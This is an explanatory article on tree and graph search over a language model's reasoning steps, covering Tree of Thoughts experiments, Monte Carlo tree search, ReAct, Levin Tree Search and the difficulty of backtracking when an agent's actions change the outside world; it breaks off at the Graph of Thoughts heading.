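# Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts: search over a language model's reasoning steps, and its limits for agents that act

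## Background: from one chain of reasoning to a search

Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts are frameworks from 2023 that use search to solve problems with a large language model. In both, an ordinary computer program calls the model many times. The program asks for several candidate next steps, obtains a score for each, and decides which to develop, drop or rework. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested Tree of Thoughts on number puzzles, writing and crosswords. Graph of Thoughts also lets the program combine several partial results into one. Its developers tested it on sorting, counting and merging documents.

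Researchers have since applied the same idea to agents, which are language models that look things up, operate websites or run code. Search is harder for agents because their steps can change things outside the text, and the search program may be unable to undo those changes.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, p(x[i] | x[1], …, x[i−1]). Once the system picks a token, it becomes part of the input for every later prediction. The model can acknowledge a mistake later in the text, but nothing in the procedure makes it do so, and the wrong token stays in place.

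Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that a model can make false claims to justify a wrong answer it has already given. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 began with "no" and supported this with a false factorisation, 13 × 745 (which is 9685). When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Over three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 gave its answer in the first token about 96% of the time. In separate sessions, it rejected 87% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers, so most of those claims followed from the opening word rather than from missing knowledge.

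A simple calculation turns this into a general worry about long answers. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and errors are never repaired, then all t steps are right with probability p^t. At 99% per step, a 100-step answer has no errors about 37% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that this is far too pessimistic, because only a small share of tokens carries real risk and models often correct themselves midway. They synthesize other people's findings and report no new measurements, so their own curves for how reliability falls with length are conjecture. But their objection to the formula holds, because the formula assumes that the system never recovers from an error.

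Independence can also fail because one error makes the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple task. In each turn, the model had to look up a word's number in a dictionary supplied in the prompt and add it to a running total. The experimenters made a chosen share of the totals in the record of earlier turns wrong, then checked whether the model did the next addition correctly from whatever total it had. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. The exception was a group of reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in this mode held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

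Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found a similar dependence within single long answers. Across more than 50 models, when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. Hard questions could explain some of this, since they produce errors throughout an answer. To isolate the effect of earlier errors, they edited the models' partial answers on one task, writing out the complement of a DNA sequence letter by letter, where no letter depends on the one before it. Planted errors still lowered accuracy on later letters, and corrupting a good beginning lowered accuracy more than repairing a bad one raised it. They scored only the final answers, not the reasoning before them, so the result is compatible with what Sinha and colleagues saw in Qwen3. A model that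 reasons afresh at each turn may be unaffected by mistakes from earlier turns, yet still make more errors after a mistake within one long answer.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency

In the prime-number example, the model gave its answer before any working. Chain-of-thought prompting reverses this order by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the model follows their pattern and writes intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a question about how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a question and an answer. When the example also showed the working (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, so 5 + 6 = 11),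 the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots instead of the reasoning steps, or write the steps after the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps, so the gain does not come merely from writing more tokens.

The method also doesn't get rid of early mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the error rate on prime numbers fell to 10% or less. But in about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, it again made claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. The early mistake was now somewhere in the chain instead of in the first word.

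Self-consistency randomly samples many different chains of thought for the same question and returns only the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 60-mile bike trip on which Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The single chain made of the most likely tokens computes 60 − 20 = 40 and leaves out the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains get 25, one as 60 − 20 − 15 and the other as 45 − 20, so 25 wins the vote. With 40 chains per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method assumes that wrong chains reach different answers while right ones agree. It also needs answers that can match, so it doesn't work for essays,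 because two good essays on the same subject will never be identical.

Neither method chooses among alternatives partway through. A chain of thought builds on whatever step the model writes. Self-consistency compares alternatives only after all of them are finished, and no chain can use a good step from another. This wastes a lot of computation when the first step determines whether a chain can succeed. In one of their number puzzles, Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains could no longer reach a correct answer after the first step. Self-consistency would still finish all of those chains and count their answers in the vote.

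### Searching a tree of steps

The alternative is to stop after each step and look at the options. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) defines a thought as "a semantic unit of task resolution". In practice, this is a piece of text that serves as one step, such as an equation, a plan or a partly sorted list. A state is the problem plus all the thoughts on one branch so far. From any state, a generator (usually the model, with a suitable prompt) proposes several next thoughts, and each makes a new state. The states therefore form a tree, with the problem alone at the root. An evaluator, which may be the same model with a different prompt, scores each state by how promising it looks.

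Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe tree search as a hybrid of the two older methods, since it samples alternatives in parallel, as self-consistency does, and deepens the good ones step by step, as a chain does. The price is size. Five candidates per step over ten steps make almost ten million complete branches, so any practical search has to leave most of the tree unexplored. Search algorithms differ in how they decide what to leave. Here is a small tree, with the evaluator's score beside each state:

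```
start
├── A   0.7
│   ├── A1   0.5
│   │   └── A1x   0.1   (dead end)
│   └── A2   0.1
├── B   0.6
│   ├── B1   0.9
│   │   └── B1x   1.0   (correct answer)
│   └── B2   0.2
└── C   0.3
```

Breadth-first search goes level by level. With a width limit of two, it keeps the two best states on each level and permanently discards, or prunes, the rest. On the first level it keeps A and B. Among their four children it keeps B1 and A1, and on the third level it finds the answer under B1. With a width limit of one, it would fail because the evaluator scores A slightly higher than B. The search would prune B and follow A to A1 and then to the dead end. A wider search is less likely to fail when the evaluator ranks states slightly wrongly, but each extra unit of width requires more calls to the model.

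Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can, then backtracks to an earlier state if the branch fails. Suppose it prunes anything that scores below 0.15. It goes to A, then to A1, where it finds only the dead end at 0.1. It returns to A, rejects A2, returns to the start, and follows B and B1 to the answer. The misleading score at the top delays the search but doesn't prevent it from finding the answer. It would have missed the answer if the evaluator had scored B below the threshold. A long, plausible but wrong branch under A would also have delayed it for as long as the scores stayed above the threshold.

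Best-first search keeps a list of every state it has generated but not yet expanded, at any depth, and always expands the one with the highest score. It expands the start and then A, which leaves B (0.6), A1 (0.5), C (0.3) and A2 (0.1) on the list. B now scores highest, so the search expands it without finishing A's branch, then expands B1 and reaches the answer. It expands four states, while each of the other two searches expands five. It needs fewer because it ranks states by score alone, even across depths, where the scores may not be comparable.

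### Monte Carlo tree search

All three algorithms ask for a score as soon as a state appears and never revise it. Monte Carlo tree search, to which the programmer Rémi Coulom gave its name in 2006 while working on the board game Go, instead builds up its scores from experience. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) counts the algorithm as a best-first method that needs no function for judging positions. It tries a state out, sees how things end, and keeps a running average. The standard version repeats four steps, which *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) lists as follows:

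1. Selection: starting at the root, the program moves down the existing tree, picking one child at each level, until it reaches a state with children it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion: it adds one of those children to the tree.
3. Simulation: from the new state it plays on with random actions until the task ends or it reaches a depth limit.
4. Backpropagation: it passes the result back up the path it took, updating the visit count and average value of every state on the way.

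The difficult part is selection. A program that always picks the child with the best average will neglect children that had bad luck on their first try. A program that spreads its visits evenly learns little about the good ones. The usual compromise is a formula that Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006 under the name UCT, for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, write it like this:

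UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

V(s) is the average result from state s so far, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent p, and w sets how much weight exploration gets. The second term shrinks as a child gets more visits. The program first tries each child once, because the formula would divide by zero for a child with no visits, and then picks the child with the highest total.

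If w = 1 and a parent has 10 visits, a child with an average value of 0.6 from 6 visits scores 0.6 + √(2.303 / 6), or about 1.22. Another child with an average of 0.4 from 2 visits scores 0.4 + √(2.303 / 2), or about 1.47. The program picks the second child despite its lower average, because two visits give little evidence of its value. With w below about 0.44, it would pick the first.

If the simulation succeeds and returns 1, the second child's average rises to (0.4 × 2 + 1) / 3 = 0.6, its total is about 1.49, and the program picks it again. If the simulation returns 0, the second child's average drops to about 0.27 and its total to about 1.16, so the program picks the first child next, whose total is now about 1.23. Over many repetitions, the tree grows deep where results have been good and stays shallow elsewhere, as the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) points out.

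Kocsis and Szepesvári also proved that the values eventually converge to those of best play by both sides, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The time this takes matters more for language models than for board games, because a random move in Go takes almost no computation, whereas a step in a search over text takes at least one call to a large model. A search over text therefore has to stop much earlier.

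### Acting, and returning to an earlier state

The steps so far have all been text, but an agent also takes actions in an environment, which is anything outside the model that responds to it, such as a search tool, a website or a code interpreter. The environment's response is called an observation. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines thoughts, actions and observations in a single loop. For example, a model asked which of two magazines is older first writes a thought saying that it needs both founding dates. Its next step is an action, searching Wikipedia for the first magazine, and it receives the first five sentences of the article as an observation. It notes the date, searches for the second magazine, compares the two dates and submits an answer. A thought doesn't affect the environment and only adds to the text that the model reads before its next step.

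In the original experiments with PaLM, ReAct did better than chain-of-thought prompting at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles (27.4% against 29.4%). A hand count of failures on those questions helps explain the mixed result. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and none with ReAct. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought failures. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful.

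There is also some doubt about why the loop helped when it did. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces ReAct's success in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions did not itself help. This is a serious objection to the claim that ReAct makes a model plan better. It matters less for Zhou and colleagues' method, which uses the loop as a format and builds a search around it.

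They added the search because ReAct on its own is a single chain. The model takes one action, reads the result and carries on, and no program compares that action with others it might have taken. To compare actions, the program must be able to go back to an earlier state and try something else. This is easy with text because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, the program can paste the earlier text back into the model's input. The model then continues as if the abandoned branch had never existed. Every algorithm described above relies on this, whether it backtracks or jumps between branches.

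For an agent, though, the state includes the environment as well as the text, and copying restores only the text. Suppose an agent on a shopping site places an order, the evaluator gives the result a low score, and the search backtracks. The program can remove the order from the transcript, but the shop still has the order, so the model is now reasoning from a false record.

How much this matters depends on the environment. Looking up a Wikipedia article changes nothing, so the agent can safely look up another. A program running in an isolated test environment can usually restart. A website may let the agent retrace its clicks if the pages have not changed. Sending a message is irreversible, and copying text does not undo it. Zhou and colleagues limit their method to tasks "where reverting between iterations is feasible".

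## Tree of Thoughts on number puzzles, writing and crosswords

In May 2023, two papers independently proposed a tree search over a language model's thoughts, under almost the same name. Most later work builds on the one by Yao and colleagues, of Princeton University and Google DeepMind. The other, *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023), describes a system for Sudoku puzzles in which a hand-written program, not the model, judges each step.

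Yao and colleagues trace Tree of Thoughts to Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who from the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions, with rules of thumb (heuristics) to pick the branch to try next. Programmers wrote such heuristics by hand for the chess computer Deep Blue, and DeepMind trained them for the Go program AlphaGo. Tree of Thoughts instead asks a language model, in ordinary words, how promising a partial solution looks. This needs no extra training, and in principle it works for any task that fits in a prompt.

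### Four design choices

To apply the framework to a task, a developer first decides how much text counts as one thought. A thought has to be large enough for the evaluator to judge, so a single token is too small. It also has to be small enough for the model to write several good and different candidates, and a whole book is too long to write coherently in one go.

The developer then chooses how to generate thoughts. The program can sample, running the same prompt several times independently, or ask the model to propose a list of different next steps in one call. Yao and colleagues sample when a thought is long and open-ended, such as a paragraph, because they expect independent samples to differ. They use proposals when a thought is a single word or equation, because independent samples would often repeat each other.

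Evaluation also comes in two forms. The model can value each state separately, with a number or a label such as "sure" or "impossible", or it can compare several states in one prompt and vote for the most promising. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as a passage's coherence. With either method, the program can ask several times and combine the answers, which takes more compute but reduces random errors.

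That leaves the search algorithm. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first and depth-first search, and left more advanced methods such as Monte Carlo tree search to others. Their three main tasks combine the choices like this:

| Task | One thought | Generation | Evaluation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | an equation (3 steps) | propose | value | breadth-first, width 5 |
| Creative writing | a plan, then the passage | sample 5 | vote 5 times | breadth-first, width 1 |
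| 5×5 crosswords | a word for one clue (up to 10 steps) | propose | value | depth-first, at most 100 steps |

### The two algorithms

In simplified form, the breadth-first version takes a problem x, a number of candidates k, a width b and a number of steps T:

```
S₀ = {x}
for t = 1 to T:
    C  = every state in Sₜ₋₁, extended by each of k new thoughts
    score every state in C
    Sₜ = the b states in C with the highest scores
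write the answer from the highest-scoring state in the last set
```

Because at most b states survive each pass, the cost rises in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

The depth-first version is a function that calls itself:

```
search(s, t):
    if t > T: record an answer from s and return
    for each of k candidate next states s′, most promising first:
        if score(s′) > threshold: search(s′, t + 1)
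```

The program backtracks by returning from a function call, without a separate instruction. When every candidate below a state has failed or scored too low, the loop ends and the function returns to the parent state, where the program tries the next candidate.

### Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. Each thought is one equation that replaces two of the numbers with their result, so every game takes three equations.

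The evaluator prompt has the model try a few combinations of the remaining numbers. The model answers "sure" if one of them makes 24, as with 10 and 14 (10 + 14 = 24). It answers "impossible" if its attempts all come out far from 24, as with 10, 13 and 13, and "maybe" otherwise. The program runs this prompt three times for each state.

The tree below is a made-up example of a search on the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. To keep it short, it uses a width of three and only a few proposals per state.

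```
4 9 10 13
├── 13 − 9 = 4    (left: 4 4 10)      sure         kept
│   ├── 10 − 4 = 6    (left: 4 6)     sure         kept
│   │   ├── 4 × 6 = 24   (left: 24)   sure         answer
│   │   └── 4 + 6 = 10   (left: 10)   impossible
│   └── 4 + 4 = 8     (left: 8 10)    impossible   dropped
├── 10 − 4 = 6    (left: 6 9 13)      sure         kept
│   ├── 13 − 9 = 4    (left: 4 6)     sure         kept
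│   │   └── 4 × 6 = 24   (left: 24)   sure         answer
│   └── 13 − 6 = 7    (left: 7 9)     impossible   kept
│       └── 7 + 9 = 16   (left: 16)   impossible
├── 9 − 4 = 5     (left: 5 10 13)     maybe        kept
│   ├── 10 ÷ 5 = 2    (left: 2 13)    impossible   dropped
│   └── 10 + 13 = 23  (left: 5 23)    impossible   dropped
└── 4 + 9 = 13    (left: 10 13 13)    impossible   dropped
```

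On the first level, the program drops 4 + 9 and keeps the other three. Keeping 5, 10 and 13 is a mistake because they cannot make 24, but the numbers look reasonable, so the model rates them "maybe". The mistake does little harm, because both of that state's children turn out to be impossible on the next level. Only two states on that level are any good, but the program also keeps a third, 7 and 9, because the algorithm as written selects the top three whatever their ratings. On the last level, the program reaches 24 and prompts the model to write out the whole solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

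Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from 4nums.com, which ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on those ranked 901 to 1,000. These are fairly hard, though people still solve most of them.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency with 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Plain prompt, then up to 10 corrections | 27% |
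| Best of 100 plain answers, picked by an oracle | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains, picked by an oracle | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, width 1 | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, width 5 | 74% |

In this experiment, Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% with a single chain to 74%, but a single chain uses far less compute than a search. A fairer comparison is the 49% GPT-4 reached when it wrote 100 chains per puzzle and the puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. This method needs an oracle to pick out the right chain, which would normally be unrealistic. But in this game a one-line program can check whether an equation uses the right numbers and equals 24, so anyone could run it. Tree of Thoughts still scored 25 percentage points higher, which is too large a gap to put down to chance on 100 puzzles.

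The search generated fewer tokens per puzzle than the 100 chains, about 5,500 compared with about 6,700, but Yao and colleagues report that it cost more, $0.74 compared with $0.47.

With a width of 1, the program keeps a single state per level and can never return to an alternative, yet it solves 45% of the puzzles. Much of the gain over a chain of thought must therefore come from comparing several next steps before committing to one. Keeping more than one state per level adds the other 29 points.

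### Creative writing

In the second task, the model receives four unrelated sentences and must write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of those sentences. In one example, the sentences are about doing a handstand, the smell of space, a woman who uses sign language to put off unwanted admirers, and how differently people see each other.

The tree has only two levels. GPT-4 writes five plans and votes five times on which is best, then writes five passages from the winning plan and votes again. In the example, a plan that took the four subjects in turn got no votes, while one that tied them together as parts of a self-help book got three. The tutorial *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) points out that the program has to stop the model as soon as it finishes a plan and paste the winning plan into the next prompt, because otherwise the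 model writes a new plan from scratch.

GPT-4 also scored the finished passages for coherence from 1 to 10. Over 100 inputs, the average scores were 6.19 for a plain prompt, 6.93 for a chain of thought (one plan, then one passage) and 7.56 for Tree of Thoughts. Because GPT-4 had also picked the winning passages in Tree of Thoughts, its scores may have been biased towards them, so some of the researchers compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 pairs similar.

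That supports the ranking, but a much simpler method did just as well. Yao and colleagues took a passage from the plain prompt and asked GPT-4, up to five times, to judge whether it was perfectly coherent and rewrite it if not. This raised the plain prompt's score from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's 7.56. Refining the tree's passages the same way raised their score to 7.91. For this kind of writing, revising one draft seems to help about as much as choosing among several.

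### Crosswords

Yao and colleagues tested depth-first search on 20 crosswords, each with five words across and five down. At each state, the program works out which letters are already filled in for the remaining clues, then asks GPT-4 five times to suggest words and give its confidence in each. It combines the suggestions into one ranked list. Later words may not overwrite earlier ones, so no branch is longer than ten steps.

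The evaluator checks every clue that is still open. Suppose the search has filled in TASKS, MOTOR and SALON as the first, second and fourth words across. The first word down, with the clue "to heap", must now fit T M _ S _. GPT-4 rates this impossible, so the program prunes the state and backtracks, even if every other clue still seems possible. After at most 100 steps, the program submits the fullest board it has reached.

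| Method | Letters right | Words right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| … with an oracle choosing the board to submit | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| … without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| … without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Backtracking mattered most. Without it, the program kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite earlier words, but it could not return to an earlier board. It got only 20% of the words right, not much better than chain-of-thought prompting.

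Pruning helped on average, but it also removed correct boards. Small crosswords contain many rare words, and GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct answer because it did not recognize the word. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues switched pruning off, the search reached the correct board in four puzzles, three of which the full version had failed to solve. It submitted only one of those four boards, because the rule for choosing a board picked the wrong one in the other three puzzles. The full version had the same problem, finding seven correct boards but submitting only four.

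With 20 puzzles, each one counts for five percentage points, so the exact figures mean little, but they illustrate a more general problem. The generator and the evaluator are the same model, so the evaluator is likely to reject a word the model doesn't recognize, even when the generator happens to produce it. Looking the word up in a dictionary would fix this, but running the evaluator again does not.

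### A checker made of rules

Long's system avoids this problem. Besta and colleagues note that, unlike Yao and colleagues' version, it uses a separate checker module to judge each step. For Sudoku, the checker is an ordinary program that looks for repeated digits. A memory stores every board so far, and a controller backtracks when the checker rejects a board or when the search has tried more than five continuations from the same board. The language model, GPT-3.5, only fills in the next few cells.

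The puzzles were small grids of three, four or five cells a side, without the usual inner blocks. Long tried ten of each size and allowed 100 rounds of conversation per puzzle. The system solved all ten of the smallest puzzles, nine of the middle size and eight of the largest. When prompted with worked examples instead, the model solved about half of the puzzles in the two larger sizes, but it got only one attempt at each. Long did not test asking the model again until the checker accepted an answer, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the tree.

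A rule-based checker never rejects a correct board, but it can miss a hopeless one. One of Long's example puzzles is this:

```
3 _ _ 2
1 _ 3 _
_ 1 _ 3
4 _ _ 1
```

Putting a 4 in the second cell of the second row breaks no rule, but it forces a 2 into the last cell of that row, and that cell's column already has a 2. The board can no longer be solved, yet the checker accepts it. Long suspects that this is why the system ran out of rounds on one of the 4×4 puzzles. In the Game of 24, GPT-4's "impossible" rating is meant to catch such cases by looking ahead as well as checking the rules. But GPT-4 can only guess, so it sometimes rejects positions that can be solved. A rule-based checker also needs new code for each kind of problem, and for many problems nobody knows how to write one.

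### How far the results generalise

Yao and colleagues also tested whether generation or evaluation limits the method. On the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of puzzles with GPT-4 in both roles and 19% with the weaker GPT-3.5 in both. With GPT-4 as generator and GPT-3.5 as evaluator it solved 64%, and with the roles reversed it solved 31%. Weakening the evaluator lowered the score by 10 points, and weakening the generator lowered it by 43. This suggests that using the cheaper model as evaluator could save money. But the result may not carry over to tasks where states are harder to judge than a few small numbers. Later researchers have measured directly how accurate an evaluator must be.

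The gains on standard benchmarks were small. With a simple version of the method (choose one of five strategies, then one of five solutions), GPT-4 went from 86% to 90% on the word problems of GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. Yao and colleagues tested only 100 questions from each, so either difference could be due to chance. They argue that chain-of-thought prompting already did well on such tasks, and that StrategyQA's "bottleneck is external knowledge, not reasoning". Search can't supply knowledge the model lacks, because it only chooses among things the model can write.

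The three main tasks are a favourable selection for Tree of Thoughts. Yao and colleagues say that they looked for problems GPT-4 could not solve with ordinary prompts, and that search may be unnecessary elsewhere. The two puzzles are also easy to search because they divide naturally into a few short steps, a bad state is often obvious immediately, and the program can return to any earlier state without penalty. Creative writing has no such clear test of success, and on that task Tree of Thoughts did no better than simple revision.

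Both puzzles are also easy for conventional software. For the Game of 24, there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to choose the three equations, and a short program can try them all almost instantly. The experiment was still a useful test of whether one general method could solve different problems without special code, but its results establish only the fairly narrow point that GPT-4 could recognise good steps in these puzzles more reliably than it could produce them on the first attempt. The percentages are now out of date, because newer reasoning models do much of this trial and error within a single answer.

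### Tree of Thoughts as classical search

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, translates the framework into terms that search and planning researchers have used for decades, to see which of their results apply to it.

The standard example is the A* algorithm, which always expands the state with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the cost of reaching state s, and h(s) is an estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, it is called admissible, and A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost solution.

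Tree of Thoughts gives no such guarantee, because neither term is what A* requires. In the Game of 24, all states on one level have the same g, so g cannot help rank them, and a half-written story has no obvious cost. The evaluator's score estimates how likely a state is to succeed, not how much work is left. Taking −log p converts a probability p into a cost, so that 0.9 becomes about 0.1 and 0.1 becomes about 2.3. But a language model can rate a good state too low, so the converted estimate is not admissible.

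Sharon examined twelve combinations of method and task from earlier papers and found that none calculates the heuristic h from an explicit model of the problem. Programs and simulators check finished answers, but a language model or another trained model produces all the intermediate estimates. This is also true of ToolChain* and Q*, which run A* over a language model's steps without A*'s guarantee of finding an optimal solution.

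The Game of 24 suggests that this gap is hard to close usefully because exact heuristics tend to be available for the problems that least need this kind of search. Once two numbers are left, a program could compute all six possible results and check whether 24 is among them. But that program would need little more code to solve the entire puzzle without a language model.

Two other differences from classical search matter even when the search offers no guarantees. Classical algorithms assume that expanding a state always gives the same children. A language model gives different ones each time, so a depth-first search that has tried every proposed candidate in a branch has not exhausted the branch. Different texts can also describe the same situation. In the tree above, the program reaches the numbers 4 and 6 by two routes and spends computation on both. Recognising such duplicates is easy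 with numbers but remains an open problem for ordinary prose.

Sharon's paper classifies methods and contains no new experiments. It shows that the choice of algorithm has varied with the depth of the task. Methods for short problems such as the Game of 24 usually compare several partial solutions before going deeper, while methods for longer problems first follow a single path to its end.

### Search guided by the model's own probabilities

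In Tree of Thoughts, much of the cost comes from asking the model to evaluate its own steps. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, leave these calls out. The model computes the probability of each token anyway as it writes, so the program gets the probability of a whole thought for free. Pendurkar and Sharon feed it into an algorithm from 2018 called Levin Tree Search, which always expands the state with the lowest value of

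cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

where g(s) is the depth of the state and π(s) is the product of the probabilities of all the thoughts that lead to it.

Suppose the model gives two first steps probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Their costs are 1.96 and 2.04, so the program expands the first. If that step has two equally likely continuations, each has a cost of 2 / (0.51 × 0.5), or about 7.8. The other first step now has a much lower cost, so the program expands it next. A depth-first search would have finished searching the first branch before trying the other, because of a difference of two percentage points. Pendurkar and Sharon call this the initial-commitment problem.

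The program expands at most c states before it reaches the finished answer with the lowest cost, where c is that cost. Each of those states costs no more than c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The probabilities of the states at the ends of the explored branches add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most c. The number of expansions is no greater than this sum of depths. If an answer lies four steps deep and the model gives each step a probability of 0.8, then c = 4 / 0.8⁴, or about 9.8. If each step has a probability of 0.5, c is 64.

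This guarantee covers only the time to reach a finished answer, which may be wrong. It also applies only to thoughts that the model has sampled, and the experiments sampled at most three per state. It is weakest on the problems that most need search. In about half of the Game of 24 puzzles, none of GPT-4's 100 chains was correct, so the total probability of a correct solution was probably below 1%. For a three-step answer, the bound would then be above 300 expansions, while Tree of Thoughts with width 5 makes only 11.

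Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin Tree Search with depth-first search on arranging blocks, logical deduction and sorting five numbers, using four small open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They capped model calls at the minimum depth-first search needed to reach an answer every time. Levin Tree Search did at least as well in all 28 comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, it proved 70.4% of the logic problems correctly, against 49.0% for depth-first search. It also solved 33.3% of the two-step block problems against 20.0%, and 6.5% of the twelve-step ones against none. With the smallest model, the two methods tied on the block problems, at 8.9% for two steps and 2.4% for four. Levin Tree Search relies on the model's probabilities, so it can't help much if they carry little information.

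How much weight the search should give those probabilities depends on the time available. Pendurkar and Sharon varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program calculates the costs. At a very low temperature, the search behaved like depth-first search. It started well but leveled off after solving about 8.5% of four-step block problems. At moderate temperatures, it started more slowly but had solved between 10.5% and 12% after 20 seconds. At the highest temperature, it spread its effort so widely that it had solved only about 2% by then.

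None of this shows how the method would do on the tasks that made Tree of Thoughts known. Sharon's classification lists Levin Tree Search as a method for the Game of 24, but the experiments excluded that puzzle because more than 40% of the smallest model's moves were invalid. They also excluded creative writing because its tree is too shallow.

### Structured action templates

Better scoring cannot help if the candidates are all alike. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, found that independent samples of a long thought are often too similar, although Yao and colleagues had assumed they would differ enough. They also found that raising the generator's temperature does little to change this. Their method specifies how the candidates should differ before generating them. A controller, which is a language model with a list of permitted actions, chooses several actions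 for each state. Each action is a template that supplies the beginning of the next thought, which the generator then continues. When the task is to argue for a ban on single-use plastics, one action might set the success of existing bans as the subject and start the step with "For example". The evaluator then scores the results, and the program keeps the best, as in ordinary breadth-first search. The controller can also end a branch early if it rates the reasoning as sufficient.

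To measure the effect, Bamberger and colleagues used NoveltyBench, a set of 100 creative prompts. Each method wrote eight responses per prompt, and a trained model counted how many of the eight were really different. In their test the actions specified a personality trait and the age of the audience. With the model Qwen3-30B at the highest temperature they tried, the results were:

| Method | Different responses out of 8 | Quality score |
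|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.41 | 2.25 |
| Chain of thought | 3.00 | 2.66 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 2.78 | 2.40 |
| Chain of thought, with the actions listed in the prompt | 3.76 | 3.23 |
| Tree of Thoughts, with the actions listed in the prompt | 3.29 | 2.70 |
| STATe-of-Thoughts | 4.94 | 3.73 |

Plain Tree of Thoughts did worse than a chain of thought on both measures. The trees were only one level deep and the program kept all eight candidates, so there was nothing to search, and the result doesn't show how well the whole framework works. It is evidence against the assumption that sampling alone provides real alternatives. Listing the actions in the prompt helped, but less than forcing the model to begin with them.

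Templates also record which choices led to which result. Bamberger and colleagues generated 5,000 arguments, had language models judge them in pairs, and fitted a statistical model that predicts an argument's quality from its sequence of actions. The order of the actions helped predict quality, beyond which actions appeared. They then used the statistical model to choose promising sequences that the search had never tried. The new arguments won 78.7% of comparisons with arguments from random sequences, and 68.0% against the best 5% of the original ones. Most of these results depend on the language models' judgments. In a check with 288 people on one topic, a judging model agreed with the majority 72% of the time, but two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time, so there was little common standard to match.

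The method also has practical limits. It needs to write the beginning of the model's reply, which the main commercial models do not allow. It cannot call outside tools, so it cannot check whether the examples in an argument are true. Like the original Tree of Thoughts search, it can only extend a branch with another step, and cannot revise an earlier thought or join the best parts of two branches.

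## Graph of Thoughts on sorting, counting and merging documents

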